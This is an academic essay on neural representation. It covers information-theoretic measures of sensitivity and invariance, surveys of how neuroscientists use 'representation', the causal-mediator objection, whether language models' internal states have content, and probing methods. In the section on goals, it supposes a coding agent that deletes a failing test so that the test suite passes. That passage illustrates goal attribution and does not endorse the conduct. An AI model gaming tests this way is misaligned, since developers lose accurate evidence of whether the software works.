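Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity, specificity and invariance using information theory. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain we are about something before we look. If x can take the values x₁, x₂ and so on, then

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. H(x|y) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once we know y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

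I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y).

Mutual information is how much learning y reduces our uncertainty about x. Like correlation, it is symmetric, so it can't by itself show which of two things represents the other.

Let s be the feature that researchers are interested in, n any other features they take into account, and r the neural response. Then:

- sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)
- specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)
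- invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of our uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature accounts for. Invariance is 1 if the other features make no further difference to the response once we know s. (Doctors use "sensitivity" and "specificity" differently, for the shares of people with and without a disease whom a test classifies correctly.)

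Sensitivity and specificity can differ. Suppose a brain region has eight equally common patterns of activity, four that occur only when a face is present and four that occur only when no face is. The pattern always shows whether a face is present, so sensitivity is 1. But identifying the pattern takes 3 bits of information, and only 1 of them concerns faces, so specificity is a third.

Researchers often estimate sensitivity with a decoder like those that read faces from brain scans. Pohl and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, because a better decoder might recover more information. High sensitivity is also less impressive than it sounds, because information about the outside world can only stay the same or shrink as signals pass from one processing stage to the next. No later stage can be more sensitive to faces than the signals from the eyes, but later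 stages tend to be more specific and more invariant.

Functionality has no formula of this kind, because whether a neural response is used depends on what it causes. Activity might spill over from an area that drives a decision into a neighbouring area that does nothing with it. The neighbour's activity would then predict the decision without affecting it. The best evidence comes from changing the neural response directly while keeping the stimulus the same. For example, when experimenters stimulated cells that responded most strongly to a certain direction of motion, monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

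### Ripe apples and red apples

Pohl and colleagues illustrate the measures with an experiment in which someone looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The researchers suspect that a certain neural response represents ripeness. If the apples are a variety that usually turns red as it ripens, and nobody accounts for colour, a response that only follows colour will seem to follow ripeness.

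As an invented example, suppose that half the apples are ripe, that 90% of the ripe ones are red and that 90% of the unripe ones are green. A colour response is high for every red apple and low for every green one. A ripeness response is high for ripe apples and low for unripe ones, but is wrong for 10% of each, regardless of colour. Both responses reduce uncertainty about ripeness from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so both have a sensitivity of 0.53. They also have the same specificity.

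Researchers can distinguish the two responses by taking colour into account. They can calculate sensitivity to ripeness among apples of the same colour, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), and invariance to colour among apples of the same ripeness. They can also switch to a variety in which ripe and unripe apples are equally likely to be red.

| Measure | Colour response | Ripeness response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness, ignoring colour | 0.53 | 0.53 |
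| Specificity to ripeness, ignoring colour | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness, given colour | 0 | 0.45 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness in the new variety | 0 | 0.53 |

With the original variety, the researchers can tell the responses apart only because one apple in ten is the "wrong" colour. If every ripe apple were red and every unripe one green, colour would leave no uncertainty about ripeness, and the formula for sensitivity given colour would divide zero by zero. More data from such apples would not help, so the researchers would have to find or make apples whose colour and ripeness varied independently.

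The result also depends on which features the researchers think of. Even after controlling for colour, they might mistake a response to smell for a response to ripeness.

### Invariance and several cues

A state's invariance is related to how many cues it responds to, because adding cues makes the state depend less on any one of them. To apply the formula to the flower that closes in the evening, let s be the time of day and n the light cue, and suppose as before that each cue is right 80% of the time. If the plant relies on light alone, its state has an invariance to light of 0. The invariance rises to 0.61 if either of two cues is enough, and to 0.79 if the state follows a majority of three cues.

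But if n stands for all the cues together, invariance falls to 0 for all these plants, because the cues completely determine the state. The same would be true of any state that depends on the world only through cues and has no random noise. Complete invariance to everything except the distal condition is therefore too strict a requirement.

A state can also be invariant without bridging, which requires several different cues that can each affect the state. Invariance requires only that certain things make no difference to it. Someone might detect ripeness by smell alone, with a response that is perfectly invariant to colour. The cricket's AN2 cell could respond to a bat's ultrasound equally well by day and by night and still have only one cue.

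Invariance across the senses comes closest to showing that a brain state represents something. Pohl and colleagues consider it "great evidence" if the same response represents the location of an event whether a person sees or hears it. They add that a response limited to one sense is harder to interpret, because the brain might represent the same feature separately for each sense.

None of the four dimensions corresponds to stabilisation. "Functional" here means only that the brain uses the response, whether or not selection or learning favoured that use. The internal states of the imaginary Misser, which reliably reaches just outside an object's path, could do as well on all four dimensions as Catcher's.

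### Number in the parietal cortex

Number representation is one of Pohl and colleagues' main examples, and the evidence for it covers all four dimensions. When a monkey picks the larger of two collections, it relies on parietal activity that varies with the number of objects.

Recordings from single parietal cells in monkeys show that the cells' firing rate depends on how many items the animal sees. Brain scans of people comparing two numbers show that parietal activity depends on how far apart the numbers are. To check that cells aren't responding to something correlated with number, experimenters vary the number of dots in a cloud while holding fixed their density, their shape or the area they cover. They have also found parietal responses to number that persist whether the items are seen or heard, and whether the number is shown as a numeral or as a collection of objects.

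The first evidence of functionality came from patients who had trouble with numbers after damage to the parietal cortex. Later, healthy people became worse at dealing with number when experimenters disrupted parietal areas with repeated magnetic pulses. Monkeys stopped responding to number when a drug silenced their number-sensitive parietal cells.

Researchers still disagree about whether the brain's responses to number are invariant to size. In 2013 Harvey and colleagues fitted models to brain scans and found that the number that produced the strongest response in a patch of cortex depended on the size of the items. Pinel and colleagues had earlier found that activity in overlapping parietal areas depended on both a numeral's value and its physical size. These areas may therefore represent a general quantity that combines number and size.

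To reconcile the findings, Pohl and colleagues suggest that different cells may respond to different mixtures of number and size. Together, these cells may carry enough information for later processes to extract number alone when a task requires it. On this account, when number doesn't matter to the task, the brain may represent only the mixture.

This possibility is relevant to Shea's claim that the monkey's rewards explain why its state represents number. If the suggestion is right, rewarding attention to number also changes how closely the activity follows number. Scans of people merely looking at dots would then be poor evidence about what the same area represents when people compare collections.

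### What researchers will call a representation

Pohl and colleagues believe that neuroscientists already agree, at least implicitly, on what kinds of evidence matter. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test how researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

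Each participant read short descriptions of fictional experiments in which someone's brain responded to pictures of things such as faces and houses. They then rated six statements about the response from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The statements were that the brain activity represented the stimuli, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

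The overwhelming majority of survey participants said that cognition involves representations. Yet when asked whether a particular brain response represented its stimulus, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", the midpoint of the scale. The answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Participants were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. The choice of description accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers in each of the first three studies, while participants' discipline accounted for less than 1%.

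Favela and Machery also changed details of the experiments to see which ones mattered:

- It made very little difference whether the response came from a single cell or a whole brain area.
- Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when an area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, though the effect was small (0.3 standard deviations). For neuroscientists the difference was smaller still and not statistically significant.
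- Learning that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether participants said "represents".
- When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented anything.

Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear, because researchers commit to little about what a representation must be like. They also call the concept confused. Machery explains in Middlebrooks's recorded discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025) that researchers use the same word for things that can be wrong, such as maps, and for natural signs that can't, such as smoke.

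The answers might reflect caution rather than an unclear concept of representation. Someone with a precise concept might also choose the midpoint, because a scan showing that an area responds to faces doesn't show how the rest of the brain uses the response. Mentioning a network provides a little of that missing information, but not the evidence an intervention would give. Respondents may also have been reluctant to speak of misrepresentation because one needs to know what an area is for before calling its response a mistake. In an exchange about their *Precis* of the paper, Favela and Machery accept that their data can't rule this interpretation out, though they find it surprising given how often scientists say that this area represents faces.

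In a commentary, Richmond (2023) calls the experiments revealing but argues that their design doesn't suit their purpose and that the conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker suggests a further experiment in which some participants would read that the activity is part of a small process found in one species, and others that it is part of a large, evolutionarily old one. This would test whether researchers care about something like stabilisation without asking them about error.

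### Could a causal mediator produce the same evidence?

Krakauer and Ramsey think there is a problem with the evidence as well as with the word "representation". In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, they argue that what neuroscientists commonly present as evidence for neural representations isn't evidence for them, and that Pohl and colleagues repeat a common mistake. They accept cognitive representations at higher levels of description, but doubt that anyone has shown individual cells or brain areas to have a representational role.

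Ramsey's automatic tap illustrates the objection. The signal from its sensor is sensitive to hands, and specific to them if little else triggers it. It is invariant to whether the hands are clean or dirty, and functional because blocking it stops the water. The signal could score close to 1 on every measure, but we can explain everything it does by treating it as a causal mediator, a link in the chain between hands and water.

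Pohl and colleagues could reply that their framework was never meant to exclude the tap, since they say it isn't designed to answer philosophical questions about what a representation is. This is a fair defence, but it limits what the four dimensions can show. They work well for distinguishing a response to ripeness from a response to colour, which helps us find out what a state represents if it represents something. They don't help answer Ramsey's other question, whether the state represents anything at all.

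Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence that depends, for example, on how higher-level computations "consume" the state. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating a rat's place cells for a location where it had previously found a reward made it behave as if it were there. This looks like an artificially produced misrepresentation, which might distinguish a representation from a causal mediator. But shining an infrared light on an automatic tap's sensor would make the water run with no hands present, and someone who thinks the cells are only causal mediators could describe both results in the same way.

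In another experiment, researchers waited for a place cell to fire spontaneously while rats slept, then stimulated a reward pathway in the brain. When the rats woke up and returned to the enclosure, they headed for the place where that cell normally fired. They had formed the association while away from that place, and they set off towards it from elsewhere in the enclosure. So other processes in the rat's brain seem to have used the cell's connection with that place to work out where to go. A causal account of this is possible, but it would have to include how activity in one cell can guide movement towards a place from elsewhere, which is close to what people mean by using a map.

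A further test, not proposed in the works discussed here, would be to stimulate the same place cells in a hungry rat and a thirsty one. The rats should behave the same way if the cells only trigger a fixed behaviour, but differently if later processes combine information about place with each rat's needs.

### Inferring a representation from behaviour

Krakauer and Ramsey criticise inferences from how cells respond. Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, defends an inference from behaviour. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, because this would explain how they found their way through mazes. Aizawa calls this kind of reasoning abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. Researchers did not discover place cells until 1971.

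Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner objected that psychologists could invent whatever unobserved ideas they needed to explain what someone said. Aizawa answers that respectable science routinely relies on abduction. One example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work on nerve cells. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all inferences to unobserved things, though Aizawa admits that it doesn't show which of these inferences are acceptable.

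It is less clear that the reply answers Krakauer and Ramsey, who object that a rival hypothesis, that the state is only a causal mediator, explains the evidence equally well. Aizawa distinguishes abduction from inference to the best explanation, which is supposed to tell us how to choose among rivals, and offers abduction without such a rule. To answer the objection, we would need behaviour that a simple mediator explains badly, such as a rat taking a new route when its usual one is blocked.

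Even then, Krakauer and Ramsey could accept that the rat has a map and still deny that its place cells represent places. Aizawa notes that scientists routinely "coordinate" hypotheses about behaviour with recordings from single cells, but says no theory explains how they do this, and calls the step a "black box". This step would have to turn evidence for a cognitive representation into evidence for a neural one.

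Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan, as Sprevak and Fallon describe them, would avoid this step. They take talk of neural representation to mean that some hidden structure governs how the whole organism behaves. The structure could take many physical forms, so what single cells respond to might hardly matter.

### Does science need a settled definition?

Favela and Machery consider three responses to an unclear concept. Scientists could make it more precise, stop using it, or accept its imprecision and ask how it is useful. Biologists used the word "gene" loosely for a long time, and this may have helped researchers in different fields talk to one another. Machery now doubts that philosophers can reform scientific terms, while Favela would prefer to get rid of "representation".

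Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists have to tolerate the ambiguity for now. Neuroscientists use the concept to explain how nervous systems produce capacities such as perception and memory. Nobody yet knows whether these explanations will involve single cells, whole networks or patterns of activity over time, so a definition that ruled some of these out could stop useful research. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa don't accept every use of the word, though, and they criticise people who use it only for professional gain.

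One of their examples suggests the concept is less open than this. Pressing on a closed eye produces spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these cells represent light and not pressure, since only the response to light helps us see. That choice depends on what the cells are for, which a theory like Shea's tries to explain, and further recordings of their responses would not justify it. So researchers already rely on function to decide what brain states represent, even if they leave open what form the representations take.

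Krakauer objects more strongly in *Where did real representations go*, a reply to Favela and Machery, calling tolerance of imprecision a "sad fate" for so important a concept. In the recorded discussion, he says that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations exist, because disease can selectively destroy people's capacity for them. He thinks neuroscientists gave the same name to something quite different, the information that cells carry about stimuli, and that this made it seem as though recording from cells could explain mental representations.

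### Which disputes could more data settle?

Some of these disagreements are ordinary scientific ones. In *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond mentions the disagreements over whether the fusiform face area represents faces or some broader category, and whether place cells represent an animal's location or the direction it intends to go. Both resemble the apple example. Experimenters can separate an animal's location from its intended direction by having it pass through the same spot on the way to different goals. They can also vary the number and size of objects independently, in tasks that do and don't require attention to number.

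Experiments could also test how later processes use a state, for example whether its effects depend on what the animal wants, or whether the same state serves several tasks. Krakauer and Ramsey ask for this kind of evidence, so the dispute over place cells may narrow as more of it accumulates. If researchers in the survey still chose the midpoint of the scale after reading about successful interventions, missing evidence would be a less likely explanation for their earlier answers.

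We can't settle by experiment whether the tap's sensor represents hands, because everyone already agrees on how the tap works. Richmond thinks neuroscience doesn't need to answer such questions. Suppose someone finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. They can treat its electrical pulses as ones and zeros, use logic as a model of its circuits, and check whether the model fits without first defining representation. In Richmond's view, neuroscientists who say that a cell represents a place are doing much the same, using a map of the enclosure as a model of what causes what in the rat's brain.

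This explains why neuroscience has made progress without an agreed definition. But we could model the tap's signal as a report about hands and the model would fit just as well, so a good fit can't be what distinguishes representations from other states. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who took part in the discussion with Krakauer, is happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representations. She objects only when people switch between the two meanings and pretend they have explained something.

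## Do trained neural networks have the functions that representation requires?

Developers can record a neural network's whole training history, so it ought to be easier to find out what functions its internal states have than it is for a monkey's parietal cortex, where nobody recorded the selection and learning that shaped it. The most disputed cases are large language models, the networks that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

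A language model starts with random parameters, which are the settings of its connections. In pre-training, developers give it a vast amount of text divided into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in the text, the model converts the tokens so far into vectors, or lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect people's judgements about which of two responses is better and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict these judgements and use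 it to score the language model's responses.

### Is this learning with feedback?

On Shea's definition, learning stabilises an outcome if producing that outcome contributed to the system's disposition to produce it. Reinforcement learning fits this definition well, because when a model's response gets a high score, similar responses become more likely.

Pre-training fits less well because the text supplies the right answer. Training raises the probability of the actual next token even if the model gave it almost none, so a model can become disposed to produce a token it has never produced in that context. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference abstract, calls it unclear whether network training is the kind of learning that can ground representational functions. But people also learn by correction. Someone who puts on prism glasses misses objects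 at first, and the errors gradually correct their reach. It would be odd to deny that the new way of reaching has the function of getting the hand to the object because it came from errors. Shea's definition therefore seems to need a broader reading, in which feedback can also stabilise an outcome by removing departures from it.

It is harder to say which outcome each stage stabilises. Pre-training minimises the model's average error, measured as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that 90% of the texts on a certain question answer it correctly and 10% repeat a myth. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% has an average error of 0.47 bits. A model that gives it 99% does worse, at 0.68 bits, because its error is so large on the texts that repeat the myth. Pre-training therefore favours matching what people write, including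 their mistakes. Post-training can favour the correct answer instead, because judges who know it will prefer it every time.

### A route from training to the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages and starts replying to them. Since it has never come across a coconut, its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them. A model that has processed only text appears to be in the same position.

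In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised version published 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. They use two standard conditions from teleosemantics: a state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have favoured it for doing so.

Language models easily meet the first condition. People write about the world, so patterns in text depend on how the world is. This link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

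The second condition is more difficult because a model's immediate function is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can also have an ultimate function, which it performs by predicting tokens and which involves the world. Their clearest route to such a function goes through post-training:

1. Judges rank responses by how accurate they are.
2. Training makes the more accurate responses more probable and the others less so.
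3. Some internal states help to produce accurate responses because they carry information about the relevant facts, and training favours them for that reason.
4. These states thereby acquire the function of carrying that information. They represent the facts, and can misrepresent them.

A model that often makes things up can still have such states, since an item can have a function that it often fails to perform. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. They are right, since many simple animals have states with content.

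They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves and developed states that track the board. The example is weaker than it looks, because the moves completely determine the board position, so a state could track the position without carrying information about anything beyond the text.

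On this account, sensors and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for content. In the robot SayCan, a language model breaks spoken instructions into steps. Nobody trained the model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the body gives the model's states no new functions. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. Some states in these models persist because they help the robot choose actions that work.

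### True, or only approved?

The post-training argument is most vulnerable at its first step, because judges can reward only what they believe is accurate. If they are wrong about 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a model that answers correctly would win their approval 90% of the time, while one that gives the answers they believe would win it every time. Training therefore favours states that track the judges' opinions wherever these differ from the facts. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* raises the general problem that a model would represent only how certain groups of people represent things, unless training selects for tracking states of the world and not merely human representations of them.

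Shea's requirement of unmediated explanation seems to make the problem worse, since accuracy explains approval only if we add that judges usually recognise it. But a monkey's reward also depends on the experimenter's beliefs, and nobody concludes that the monkey represents the experimenter's opinion about which bucket holds more. The experimenter has counted the objects, so the opinion almost always matches the number. There is a similar case for saying that a model represents the world if its judges have looked up the answers, or if its developers reward it for computer code that runs correctly. If the judges go by what sounds right, their approval explains the reward better than the facts do. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to subjects where training emphasised accuracy, but it seems to need a further limit to subjects where someone could check the answers.

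### Training history or present use?

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the usual consequence of making functions depend on history. If an untrained model's random parameters happened to match a trained model's exactly, the untrained model's states would still represent nothing, although even brief training would begin to give them functions. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its parameters result from the original's training.

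*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), another conference abstract, proposes that a model's functions come from the people who design, deploy or use it. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only taught it to predict text. The function of each part is whatever it contributes to answering those questions, whether or not any engineer knows about it. For example, the Romans wanted concrete that would withstand seawater, and certain minerals helped it do so by forming tiny plates that resist fractures. On this view, forming the plates was the minerals' function, although no Roman could have known about the plates.

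This proposal suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at the job people now give it. It also avoids the problem about approval, since users may want true answers whatever the judges rewarded. But it makes content change with the user. If one company deploys a model to report the news and another deploys the same model to write fiction, the same state could have different contents even though nothing inside the model differs. The proposal also wouldn't satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière, because content would depend on human purposes. Shea can allow functions of both kinds, as long as we say which one a given explanation uses.

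### Representations or look-up tables?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends representational explanations of model behaviour without appealing to history. A state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- it carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit this information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature; and
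- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman offers these as sufficient conditions and leaves open whether they are necessary. Behaviour is robust if minor changes in the circumstances would not disrupt it. The behaviour need not be successful, because someone who always reads a map the wrong way round reliably gets lost but still has a map.

Two experiments count against the rival view that a language model works like a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs and has no answer for an input that isn't on it. When researchers trained Othello-GPT on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games that included them. In the second experiment, a language model saw 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, and then had to name other colours from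 their codes. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, and 36% when the researchers shifted all the codes in a systematic way so that memorised pairs would not help. With randomly shuffled codes, the figure was only 13%.

Yetman concludes that representation is the only serious explanation left for cases like these. That seems premature, because ruling out look-up tables doesn't rule out causal mediators, which can also deal with new inputs. The signal in Ramsey's automatic tap, for example, meets all four conditions, with hands as the feature, but Krakauer and Ramsey would call it a causal mediator. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, similarly warn that success at a difficult task doesn't by itself justify a representational explanation. Yetman agrees that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, and recommends looking inside the model.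 Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière try to answer.

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster take a less favourable view in *Mental, scientific, and artificial representations* (2026). According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science in what it implies about content, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. This fits how machine-learning researchers often apply the word to any layer's activity, without asking whether that activity could misrepresent anything or whether later layers use it.

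Yetman also thinks this usage is too loose to be helpful, so the two views are closer than they appear. A network could contain states that meet a stricter standard even if researchers also use the word for other things. But the fact that AI researchers call a state a representation doesn't show that it meets that standard. *The Concept of Representation in ML* finds this shift from the loose meaning to the stricter one in claims that different AI models develop similar representations because they all reflect a single underlying reality. It argues that similarity between the models isn't enough to support so strong a conclusion.

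### Which part of the network?

Training adjusts the parameters, but the model's activity changes with every input. The vehicle of a representation could be a single artificial neuron, a pattern of activity across many neurons or a region in the space of possible patterns. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that we shouldn't choose just one. Some content may belong to directions in this space, which can involve many neurons at once, and some to the distances between vectors. Models can use those distances because their attention heads calculate how closely the vectors for different tokens are related. Mallory holds that relations between vehicles represent relations between things only if some operation in the network exploits them, much as Shea requires for structural correspondences.

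The same question arises on a larger scale when developers connect a language model to a memory, a search engine and other programs. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content then belongs to the model, to a planning component or to the whole system. The answer may differ from state to state, because the parts can have different histories and functions.

### How many cues does text contain?

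A model that takes only text can still meet Shea's first condition for robustness, which requires a range of different inputs, because text, like light, can carry many cues. "It is raining in Paris", its French translation and a complaint about wet shoes outside the Louvre consist of different tokens. If a model learns to respond to all three with the same internal state, that state links inputs that have little in common except what they indicate.

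It doesn't follow that the state represents the weather. The English and French sentences say the same thing, so the state might track only what the text says. Different wordings of one claim are also likely to be wrong together, which is a reason to count them as one cue. Reports from different witnesses are better evidence because they can provide separate cues. Suppose a model reads three weather reports that err independently, and has a state that follows the majority. Like the state in the three-cue flower, this state could match the weather more closely than it matches any one report. It would lose this advantage if all three reports copied a single source.

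The second condition requires success in a range of relevant external conditions. During pre-training, only the text varies, because the next token is already fixed and the model's output changes nothing outside the model. A chatbot faces more variation. If a company gets a new chief executive after training ends, a model that relies on what it learned will keep giving the old name, so its earlier success was not robust to that change. A model that can search the web could answer correctly both before and after the change. An agent that runs programs and edits files can meet the condition more fully if it finds another way to finish its task when a file is missing or a command fails.

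Success can also depend on conditions that nobody has thought to vary. Yetman discusses BERT, an earlier language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another partly by checking whether the second sentence used only words from the first. This shortcut works on many standard tests, but it implies that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". Yetman argues that how robust a behaviour must be depends on the task we want to explain. This is reasonable, but it makes over-attribution easy. Almost any shortcut is robust if we define the task narrowly enough, so anyone who calls such behaviour robust should say under which conditions.

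### When would a state be a goal?

An agent that finishes its task in several ways may seem to have a goal. Shea's *Representation and Agency* (2026) distinguishes outcome-directedness, which concerns only a system's behaviour, from goal-directedness, which involves internal representations. Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them inside a model.

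Ward's condition at least gives us something to look for inside a network. A goal should be able to bring about one outcome through different behaviours, while a trigger need not. A state that only makes a chatbot produce one stock refusal would be a trigger. Suppose instead that a coding agent has a state that leads it to correct a faulty line of code or install a missing program, depending on which is stopping the software from passing its tests. This state has a better claim to be a goal, because the different actions compensate for different circumstances. The agent performs both actions by producing tokens, but they can still be different behaviours, just as a monkey's behaviours differ even though it performs them all by contracting muscles.

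The goal may not be the one the developers intended. If the same state also leads the agent to delete a test that the software fails, the state's content is more likely to be "make the tests pass" than "make the software work". This would be unsurprising if training rewarded passing tests, since working software would then explain the reward only because it made the tests pass.

A system with such states might still not be much of an agent. Instrumentalists, who attribute goals from patterns in behaviour, require some coherence, because a system that constantly undermined its own efforts would not show a suitable pattern. Theories like Shea's assign content to internal states individually, so they don't guarantee any coherence. For example, a system could have one state that directs it to free disk space and another that directs it to keep backups. It could delete the backups, restore them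 and delete them again, making no lasting progress on either goal even though each action serves one of them.

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, therefore argues that agency also requires mechanisms that keep goals coherent, for example by weighing them against one another in a fairly stable way. These mechanisms matter more as systems choose actions in more complex ways, because one action then has more chances to undo another. Shea treats this as a matter of degree, and human agents are often incoherent. Developers might design such mechanisms into a system or produce them through training. To find out whether a language model has them, we would have to see whether it weighs the same goals similarly across tasks and conversations. Success at a single task, even one with many steps, would not show this.

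## How can experiments on neural networks avoid over-attribution?

Neuroscientists can usually record from only a small fraction of an animal's brain cells, whereas researchers studying a neural network can read and change any number in it and rerun the same input as often as they like. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that little except computing power limits this access. But a network has so many numbers, and there are so many ways to combine them, that a researcher looking for a representation of almost anything will probably find something that looks like one.

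### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Yetman gives the example of a program that translates between English and French. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, a researcher records the layer's activations for many sentences and trains a probe to predict the language from those activations alone. If the probe predicts the language well on new sentences, the activations carry this information.

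Like the decoders that read faces from brain scans, a probe shows that something could use the information, but not that the network does. To test whether the network does use it, researchers intervene by changing some activations partway through a run, letting the rest of the network continue, and seeing what happens to the output. In one common version, they copy activations from the run for one input into the run for another.

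Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses both tools to test for representation. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- it carries information about the property;
- the network uses that information to perform its task; and
- the activations could misrepresent the property.

The first condition holds if researchers can train a probe that makes few errors on inputs outside its training set. Harding argues that such a probe's success also shows that the correlation is exploitable in Shea's sense, because the correlation must hold for some general reason. This seems too generous. The new inputs usually come from the same collection as the training set, so the probe would succeed even if the correlation held only in that collection.

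Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Researchers suspect that some of its activations represent the subject as singular, and want to test whether the model uses this information. They alter these activations so that probes can no longer tell whether the subject is singular or plural, while probes for other properties give almost the same results as before. If the model now gives "is" and "are" 50% each, it was using the information. If it gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it also does worse at the task, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the alteration must have disturbed something else. Harding therefore requires the output to get worse "in an expected way".

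To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts with a mistake the model makes. Suppose that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher alters the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the explanation that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

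In both tests, it is hard to leave other properties unchanged, because the same activations carry information about many of them and researchers can check only the ones they think of. One popular method trains a linear probe, removes the information it used, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that this can also change the results of probes for other properties. Copying activations from a second input avoids some of this trouble if the two inputs differ only in the property of interest, but such pairs are hard to find outside simple cases. Copying also assumes that the network represented the second input correctly, which is risky when the aim is to explain the network's mistakes.

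Harding's test for misrepresentation can also miss harmless errors. If the monkey mistakes five objects for seven when the other bucket holds ten, correcting the error won't change its choice. Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions, partly because a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works well for a driver who stays on them. But a better response might be to test the correction on other inputs too. If the other bucket held six objects, correcting seven to five would change the monkey's choice.

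A bigger problem for our purposes is that Ramsey's automatic tap seems to meet all three conditions. It even passes the test for misrepresentation, since a shiny saucepan might set off the sensor, and correcting the signal would then stop the water. Harding offers the conditions only as "important building blocks" for a complete theory. An experiment that confirms all three may still have found only a causal mediator. We also need to know whether the state links several cues and whether training gave it its role.

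### When the probe learns the property itself

A network's activations often preserve nearly all the information in the input. A powerful enough probe could then learn to compute almost any property of the input from them, just as it could from the input itself, so we would learn little about the network from the probe's success.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect over-attribution. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained probes of the same design to read these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang call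 the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

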